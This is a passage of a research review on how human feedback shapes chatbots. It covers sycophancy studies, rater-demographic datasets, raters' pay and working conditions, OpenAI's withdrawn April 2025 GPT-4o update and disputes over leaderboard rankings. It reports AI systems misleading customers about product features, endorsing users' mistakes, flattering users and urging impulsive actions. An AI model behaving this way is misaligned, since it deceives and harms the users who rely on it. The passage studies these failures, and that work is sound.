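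Although these figures come from real people, the feedback used to train the chatbots did not. The participants were also assigned requirements and chose from a few set questions with prepared replies. In the shop, whether the advice was good depends on a single fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are harder to simulate when they depend on many steps over a long time, as with advice about a career or an illness.

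Some of the same researchers then examined what chatbots trained on immediate ratings claim. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, varied the chatbot's information about the feature a customer wanted, and counted how often it told the customer that the product had it:

| Chatbot's information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
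| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations occurred equally often, so before training the chatbot's information supported 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it supported only 39%.

The researchers checked whether this happened because training made the model worse at working out which products had the feature. They asked it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its internal belief. After training, its claims to customers followed these probabilities much less closely. The researchers conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth reliably, more than it had become confused about it. This assumes that multiple-choice probabilities are a fair measure of a model's internal representations.

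A language model classified the chatbot's claims, so these counts don't depend on human raters. The paper also reports that training increased subtler faults, such as vague wording and true but misleading statements. Those findings are less secure, because the people Liang and colleagues asked to identify such faults barely agreed with one another (alpha between 0.03 and 0.18).

### Training for warmth

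A model can also become more sycophantic without any training on approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a language model to rewrite chatbot replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. People's only role was to confirm that the new models seemed warmer and to check the automatic marking.

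Training models for warmth raised their error rate on questions with known answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed about the same, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score dropped.

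To test whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. But the warm and cold training replies may have differed in more than warmth. For example, if the warm rewrites softened corrections, the models may have learned directly to correct people less.

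*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found the effect was weaker and less consistent when two models were instructed, rather than trained, to be warm. When users stated wrong beliefs, error rates rose by as much as 14 points.

These results suggest another way that RLHF could make models sycophantic. Even if raters never favour an answer because it endorses a mistake, they may favour friendly answers, and training on that preference could make the model endorse more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train on raters' preferences. If this happens, removing the comparisons in which raters approved a false belief would not be enough to prevent it. The developer would also have to test the model on conversations with people who are upset or mistaken,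 because its scores on standard knowledge tests may not fall.

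## Surveys across populations: whether it matters who rates

A model trained on approval learns from the particular people its developer hired. About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's training judgements, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports only 115 raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. HH-RLHF doesn't show which rater made each choice, so researchers can't use it to find out whether, for example, older raters chose differently from younger ones. Several newer datasets include raters from many backgrounds and link each person's ratings to their answers to questions about their life.

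### Four datasets that record who the raters are

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers the most countries. Its participants were 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The US and UK samples roughly matched the census for age, ethnicity and gender, but the full sample skewed white, Western and educated.

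The researchers asked each person to have six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The person rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) studied how people judge the safety of conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 people in the US to rate a set of 350 conversations, aiming for equal numbers in every combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. One "yes" was enough for the conversation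 to count as unsafe. The team later dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing.

A second DICES set has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the US and India, each of whom judged only some of the conversations. Some are hard to judge. In one, which *SimBench* (2025) reprints, a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans on Prolific score 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests, and they gave raters questionnaires on their values, moral views and empathy.

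Community Alignment is the largest of the four. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, hired 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Raters picked the best of four answers, and two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers.

### How much a rater's background explains

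Li and colleagues measured how much of the variance in PluriHarms scores, meaning how widely they spread, they could predict from different kinds of information:

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

If the scores had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 30 points, these figures would mean that features of the request typically move the predicted score up or down by about 16 points, raters' traits by about 5, and combinations of traits by about 8.

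People who had experienced more online toxicity, or who used social media more, gave higher harm scores. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. On their own, race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not help predict scores.

Li and colleagues reasonably argue that the small share is partly a result of the design, because most of the variation comes from the requests. Nearly everyone will score a request for help with trafficking above a question about the weather, so raters' characteristics can't explain that difference.

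Group differences that explain a small share of the variance can also be large on a few requests. Suppose two groups of equal size agree on 95% of requests but differ by 40 points on the rest. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the groups would account for only about 2% of the variance. Li and colleagues looked for such patterns by testing whether raters' traits mattered more for some types of request. They found several, but the effects were small. For example, political affiliation slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

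A person's scores were easier to predict from their other scores than from the group's averages. When GPT-4.1 saw 100 of a person's scores, its predictions for the other 50 requests were off by an average of 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Part of this improvement may come simply from learning how harshly the person scores.

The DICES results are harder to summarise in a single figure. Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters agreed with others of the same race or ethnicity. Latino raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability, which normally corrects for chance agreement, while white raters agreed most by two simpler measures. This could happen if white raters more often gave the same common answer, such as "safe". These measures don't show how far the groups differed from each other, because two groups can agree equally well internally and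 still reach opposite verdicts.

Professional background made a clearer difference. The raters' majority verdict differed from the verdict of Google's safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the raters didn't know.

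Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to rank the 21 models separately for different groups. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among people in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. These were among the largest changes, but rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied a lot. A researcher would have to show that random groups of the same size rarely produce a seven-place change before attributing one to region.

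People in different regions asked the models about different things. Americans asked about abortion more than people anywhere else, so a model that handles abortion badly could rank lower in the US even if people everywhere have the same taste in answers.

### Whose values the models express

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from US opinion surveys to language models. Aroyo and colleagues describe the study as testing how well the models' answers represented the US population and how they compared with the views of demographic groups. The models tested are now several generations old, and people rarely use chatbots to answer opinion surveys.

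Zhang and colleagues later ran a larger test with everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the same five countries as Community Alignment. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose among four answers. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

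Most of the prompts concerned one of two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. For example, if a user says they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

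In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both scales. The 21 models Zhang and colleagues tested gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive answers in English, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the same range as the models'. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and security values in Hindi.

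People probably differed less than their positions on the scales suggest, because each position came from only about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would land at least 0.2 from the middle about a quarter of the time. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

This lean limits what a diverse group of raters can teach a model. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. In the other 85%, religious raters had no such answer to choose, so they could not express a preference for one. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Community Alignment uses answers generated in this way.

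### A public survey on a company's rules

Developers can also ask the public about the rules they write for their models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about its Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ. They did not have to read the Spec, because GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to it and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

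People's rankings and GPT-5's agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an uncertain measure of support for the Spec, because GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences and may have matched people's rankings partly for that reason.

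OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether the new wording raised agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed some things the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

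Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI says its reviewers considered risks participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass manipulation. It did not check the final proposals with participants. It focused on preferences that most of them shared and left their disagreements for later research.

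### When raters read the question differently

Two groups can give different ratings because they want different things or because they understand the question differently. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a question about which answer is more "helpful" can lack this property, because raters may read the word as informative, emotionally supportive or practical.

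Suppose a user has just received a frightening diagnosis. Answer A explains the treatment options, and answer B offers comfort but few facts. One rater says A is more helpful and another says B is, though both might agree that A is more informative and B more comforting. They may even agree that this user needs comfort first.

A personalised model trained on the two raters' choices would learn to give the first rater facts and the second one comfort. It might then give the first rater a list of treatments when they wanted sympathy. It is better to ask raters separately how informative and how comforting each answer is, and which matters more in this situation. If they still disagree about what the user needs, their values really do differ, and a personalised model may be reasonable.

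Showing raters the same material twice won't reveal this problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or using a statistical test called differential item functioning, which compares people who gave similar answers to related questions. If two groups give an answer the same scores for information and comfort, but one rates its helpfulness at 70 and the other at 50, they probably understand "helpful" differently.

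OpenAI's researchers asked more specific questions in the same survey, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants first ranked the answers to a prompt, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria included presenting both sides and taking a clear position. A ranking alone would not show which of these a participant cared about.

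The researchers also made a shorter version of the criteria, with up to four compatible ones per prompt, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. So although clearer questions help show what people disagree about, someone still has to decide whose criteria to use.

### Whether different raters would produce a different model

Kirk and colleagues argue that developers need to consider carefully who gives feedback. In a simulation based on PRISM ratings, they let 100 people from one group choose a model for everyone, then calculated how well it suited the rest. When only men in the US sample chose, other people tended to be worse off than when a representative sample chose. When only white people chose, average ratings across the population were slightly better, but non-white people were worse off.

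Other evidence suggests that the choice of raters matters less. The effect of changing the mix of raters depends on how far apart the groups' ratings are. If men score requests 5 points lower than women, raising men's share of the raters from 50% to 80% lowers the average score by only 1.5 points. InstructGPT's reward models also carried over well to new raters, though these came from the same group of contractors.

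Hitzig and colleagues tested this with more varied people. They scored new answers using the criteria from their survey, then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank the answers. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer in slightly more than 60% of comparisons. The criteria therefore also applied to people who had not helped to write them, but they predicted individual choices only modestly.

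These findings are compatible because most changes in the mix of raters may have little effect on average, while a few contested subjects produce large differences. On a request where men and women differ by 40 points, the same change in the mix would move the average rating by 12 points. A developer who looks only at scores averaged across requests could miss that shift.

Surveys can't show how much of such a difference would remain after training. Kirk and colleagues simulated a choice among finished models and did not train new ones. The closest evidence on training that Aroyo and colleagues describe comes from programs that detect abusive language, which resemble reward models more than chatbots. They cite a 2020 study by Al Kuwatly and colleagues in which raters' first language, age and education affected how well such programs worked. They also cite Goyal and colleagues (2022), who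 found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from other raters, and that these differences could affect a model's performance.

Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots using PRISM prompts, with GPT-4o in place of human raters. GPT-4o always chose the answer it judged closer to a given value, such as tradition, much as a group of raters with identical views might. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, training barely changed the chatbots, and GPT-4o preferred the trained versions to the originals only about half the time. When the answers represented diverse values, it preferred the trained versions about 70% to 90% of the time. Even raters who agree completely will therefore have little influence on a model if the answers they compare are all alike.

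To measure how real groups of raters affect what a model learns, a researcher could train one model on older raters' choices and another on younger raters' choices, using the same prompts and answers. The researcher would also need to train two models on random halves of all the raters. If those two differed as much as the first two, there would be no evidence that the raters' age had changed what the models learned.

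## Fieldwork and reporting: the conditions in which raters work

Participants in PRISM and OpenAI's survey gave researchers their own opinions, but many of the people whose judgements train commercial models are doing a job for a client. The client writes the instructions, and someone checks the ratings and can withhold pay or stop sending work. If disagreeing with the checkers costs money, a rater who prefers answer B but expects them to prefer A would sensibly choose A. The reward model is then trained on the rater's guess about what the client wants.

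### How developers choose and instruct raters

InstructGPT is unusually well documented. Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.
- Candidates ranked outputs by quality, and the researchers again compared the rankings with their own.
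- Candidates wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a range of backgrounds.

The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a score of 6 for the written replies, though the final choice was subjective. The agreement cutoff would exclude careless people, but also people whose tastes differed from the researchers'.

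The screening probably made little difference on most prompts. A second group, hired from the same sources without screening, had similar preferences and agreed with one another slightly more often (77%) than the screened raters (73%). But only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content, so overall averages would barely change even if screening affected the judgements on those prompts.

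The contractors then had to follow rules for weighing one quality against another. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually ranked above helpfulness. A less truthful or more harmful answer could still win if it was much more helpful, was only slightly worse on truthfulness or harmlessness, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. For example, a recipe with one small error could beat an accurate but far less helpful one, but this exception did not apply to advice on medication. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions during the project, so ratings from different months may follow different rules.

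Anthropic gave its raters more freedom in 2022. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a paper by Bai and colleagues at the company, who mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They selected people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, not for agreement, and banned only a few for very poor work. Google DeepMind took a third approach the same year, asking raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

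A rating therefore means something different in each project. OpenAI's ratings come closest to the researchers' own judgement, applied by other people. Anthropic's reflect more of what the workers themselves thought, but those workers were not representative of the public. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), all of them lived in the US, 68% were white and more than 70% had a university education.

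### Interviews with data workers

Miceli and Posada (2022) give the fullest account of how workers respond to such instructions. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, they studied three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 instruction documents, observed the work, and interviewed 41 workers, six managers and eight clients. Most of the tasks involved labelling images, posts or videos. The task closest to rating a chatbot was choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions.

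One set of instructions included both "We value your individual opinion" and the warning "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." The client decided what counted as low quality. A machine learning engineer in Germany told the researchers that "noise" is whatever doesn't fit the guidelines. A Venezuelan worker who labelled hateful posts said the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He said the client marked work as wrong when it disagreed. His label would then reflect what he had learned about the client rather than his own reading of the post.

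Workers had strong reasons to comply. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average, when, by their estimate, the country's minimum wage was about $1 a month. They could withdraw money only after earning between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before that lost what they had earned. One woman with diabetes paid for her insulin with money from this work.

Experienced workers also helped others by writing guides in Spanish that explained the English instructions and gave tips on avoiding a ban. Such guides probably prevent misunderstandings, but they also mean that workers' answers are not independent. If a guide explains the instructions wrongly and 50 people follow it, all 50 may make the same mistake, and the client won't detect it by checking whether their answers agree.

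Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers through online groups, so their sample leaves out people who work without such contacts. Their fieldwork also predates the boom in chatbot rating. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to RLHF. They invited 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their social position shaped their judgements of language-model outputs, and interviewed five of them. They argue that developers often treat raters as interchangeable, which hides this influence.

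Workers outside Venezuela also depend on this work. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a survey of several hundred platform workers, 83% gave financial necessity as their main motive and three in four relied on platforms to pay their bills. The survey covers data work in general, and some accounts of rating work describe better conditions. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey enjoyed the task and thought the pay fair, but only 19 of about 40 responded. One of the two companies that managed the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, says it pays at least the local minimum wage and lets people appeal against bad reviews.

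### Pay, deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

Reporters have written most about the contractors who rate Google's products. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed workers at two of the contracting firms, Appen and Accenture. They described reviewing answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, at great speed for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

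The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, published in September 2025, reports interviews with 10 current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters judge Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI summaries of search results. They described punishing deadlines and exposure to disturbing material without proper support. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on the same interviews, adds that guidelines changed rapidly and quotes a rater who did not know how the work was being used. The Nation (2025) had reported in May on raters' demands for better pay and job security, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine. Ten people can't represent a workforce of up to 12,000 across Google's contractors, according to one estimate in The Nation, but their accounts match what Bloomberg heard at other firms.

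*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of Google employees and contractors) and TechEquity (an advocacy group), is a larger survey that covers several companies. It is based on responses from 160 US data workers, 15 of whom were also interviewed, between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited three unpaid hours a week would earn about $13.60 for each hour at the computer.

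Many respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and the survey included content moderators and others who don't rate chatbots. So the percentages are poor estimates for raters as a whole, but they do show that the problem goes beyond a few isolated cases.

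Raters given unfamiliar tasks are in the same position as the participants in the oversight experiments, who researched each question for 20 minutes and did no better than if they had copied the model's answers. Raters working to a deadline may have far less time.

Raters paid by the piece earn less per hour if they take time to check facts. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models, paid five cents a rating and expected each to take 20 seconds, or $9 an hour. A rater who spent a minute on each rating to check a fact would earn $3 an hour, while one who skimmed for 10 seconds would earn $18. The study required raters to review all their scores at the end and sign a statement that they were accurate, but this is a weak check on ratings made without looking up the facts.

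### The market for experts

As models improve, fewer people can tell whether their answers are right, so companies have started to recruit specialists. AFP (2025) reports that Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was advertising for people who knew biology, Malay, or how to write computer code and explain it in Spanish. In 2023, GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had already formed a group of "super raters" that included writers and teachers. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the company later hired people for this work through other contractors for lower pay.

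| Work | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling data in Argentina, 2019 | $1.70 | Miceli and Posada |
| Rating Bard, 2023 | From $14 | Popular Science |
| US data work, 2025 (median) | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Rating for GlobalLogic, 2025 | $16–21 | The Guardian |
| GlobalLogic "super raters", later hires | $18–22 | Outlook Business |
| GlobalLogic "super raters", first hires | $28–32 | Outlook Business |
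| Expert tasks advertised by Outlier, 2025 | $30–50 | AFP |

Advertised rates can overstate what experts earn. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by someone who trains models on such data, describes work that Mercor and Surge AI, two suppliers of expert labour, advertise at $50 an hour. Experts write questions for a model and are paid nothing for any that it quickly gets right. An expert who spends an hour on each question and has half of them rejected earns $25 an hour. The rule also rewards experts for any question the model fails, which could include ambiguous questions as well as hard ones.

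The business has grown quickly. AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive* reports that Mercor's annual recurring revenue was $1 billion in April 2026 and that more than 30,000 contractors together earn over $2 million a day. That averages about $67 each a day, which is less than an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour, so many of them must work short hours or earn less than the advertised rate.

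Specialists should recognise errors that other raters miss, but their knowledge doesn't remove the other pressures. A doctor with two minutes to rate a long answer may still judge it by its tone, and a doctor who risks losing the work for disagreeing with the client's checkers has the same reason as other raters to guess what the checkers want.

### Raters who ask a language model

A worker on piece rates can also save time by having a language model do the task. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records, which can reveal pasted text, and a program they trained to recognise machine-written summaries.

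Summarising is an especially easy task to hand to a chatbot, and Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether the estimate applies to other work. The models and the workers' habits have also changed since 2023. Chatbot use would be harder to detect in preference comparisons, because a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better only clicks a button and leaves no text to examine.

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices could even make the data look better, because copying raises agreement. Suppose people would split evenly between two answers, but 40% of raters copy the same chatbot. The answer it picks then gets 70% of the votes, and two raters agree 58% of the time instead of 50%. A client who selects raters for agreement would tend to keep the ones who copy. The developer would also be paying for human judgement while training partly on an LLM judge's preferences, including any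 bias towards longer answers.

### From working conditions to model behaviour

The interviews, surveys and reports show that many raters work under these conditions. Whether the conditions change how a trained model behaves is a separate question, and the evidence differs by condition.

The evidence is strongest for instructions. In the dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture often scored harmful answers above safe ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, cites work by Parmar and colleagues to support the claim that unclear instructions can bias the feedback and, through it, the model. It also reports that Stiennon and colleagues, who made OpenAI's 2020 summary dataset, blamed low-quality feedback for a problem in earlier work, though this was an explanation after the event rather than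 an experimental result.

Researchers mostly have to infer how any effects of pay and deadlines on ratings carry over to the models trained on them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote conversations for an AI system that looks up documents. Seven internal workers earned an hourly wage, and 40 external workers were paid for each conversation the client accepted. But the internal workers were also much older, generally had more experience and could ask the researchers questions directly, so a difference in quality could have several causes. The study also concerns the quality of the data, not the behaviour of a model trained on it.

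In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the time limits applied only to the people who judged the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that hurried raters accept convincing errors, but not whether training on hurried raters' judgements makes models produce more of them.

Lambert says it is an open question whether repeatedly labelling preferences changes a person's own preferences, and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

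### A proposed test for stress and fatigue

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how to look for one such effect. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that a model trained on those raters' choices learns to answer distressed users in this way. They have no data from raters and do not claim that this has happened to any particular model.

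Some raters may also work on content moderation, and the strain of seeing violent or abusive material there could carry over into their rating work. Others may meet distressing prompts in the preference work itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation and that there is little on preference rating.

An example with invented figures shows how the effect of strain on raters could survive averaging. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases. If raters would otherwise split evenly, the comforting answer wins 53% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove the gap. If k is the strength of optimisation, as in the earlier discussion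 of sycophancy, training at k = 10 would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3, raising its share from 50% to 77%.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between raters within a group is 0.1, their judgements carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

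A developer with records of who rated what, and when, could test the hypothesis directly by checking whether raters' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The test would need to allow for changes in topic, model and instructions. Drift would support the hypothesis and stable choices would count against it, though a drift towards comforting answers could also come from something else that changed at the same time.

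Because developers rarely release such records, outsiders would have to look for traces in the models' answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose measuring how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives before suggesting help. If the hypothesis is right, validation should come earlier and increase mainly on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, and stay near normal on factual questions. But deliberately training a chatbot to comfort distressed users would produce the same pattern, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that tracing it to raters would take data on the raters or a controlled experiment.

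The planned pilot would only test whether the measurements work, by comparing how three training stages of a small Tülu 3 model answer 200 prompts. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in that model's preference training, so even a clear result would provide no evidence about tired or distressed human raters.

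## Deployed systems: users' approval compared with what served them

Companies can see how users rate a chatbot, but they rarely learn whether its answers helped those users. In a few cases, the ratings can be compared with other evidence, such as expert testers' misgivings or the time a job took. Someone still has to decide what counts as serving the user, and some of those decisions are easier to defend than others.

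### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the new version as overly flattering or agreeable and attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

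OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the reward, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, although neither signal has changed.

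Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured what the training had rewarded. A model could do as well on it by becoming more agreeable as by becoming more useful.

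The only warning came from staff who try out each new model by talking to it. Some said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Faced with a choice between these impressions and the favourable numbers, it released the update because users had liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

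By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That should help when users come to regret an answer, but not when they never discover it was wrong.

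OpenAI used its own Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, to judge that the update had served people badly. Neither account measures what happened to the people who used the update, and some of them may have wanted a warmer chatbot, though few people would defend one that urges impulsive actions.

The episode is also limited evidence about thumbs ratings, because the update combined changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI says only that its "early assessment" is that each may have contributed. It gives no results from training the same model without the thumbs signal, a comparison that would show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

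### Votes on a public leaderboard

In the same month, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high Arena ranking for one of them, Maverick, but visitors to the site had voted on an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked much lower when Arena added it. The original votes may have fairly recorded what visitors liked, but they were a poor guide for anyone choosing a model to download.

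*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies more generally. Arena let companies test unreleased versions privately, and the researchers counted 27 from Meta in the period before Llama 4. When a company tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 15 points too high.

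Arena disputed several of the paper's figures. It replied that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, and that it is not unfair for some developers to choose to submit more versions than others. New votes after a release should remove the part of a score that was luck, but not an advantage that came from tuning a model to voters' tastes. Arena's correction for style covers only the features it measures.

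Both sides of this dispute take voters' preferences as the standard but disagree about whether the ranking reflects them accurately. Nobody measured whether the winning answers helped the people who asked.

### Advice after a quarrel

Chatbot users often ask for advice about arguments with friends or family, and being told they are right may please them without helping them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how this kind of advice affects people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

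The researchers first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged that they did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts that way. On more general requests for advice, which they did not select by verdict, the models also endorsed people's actions more often than human advisers did.

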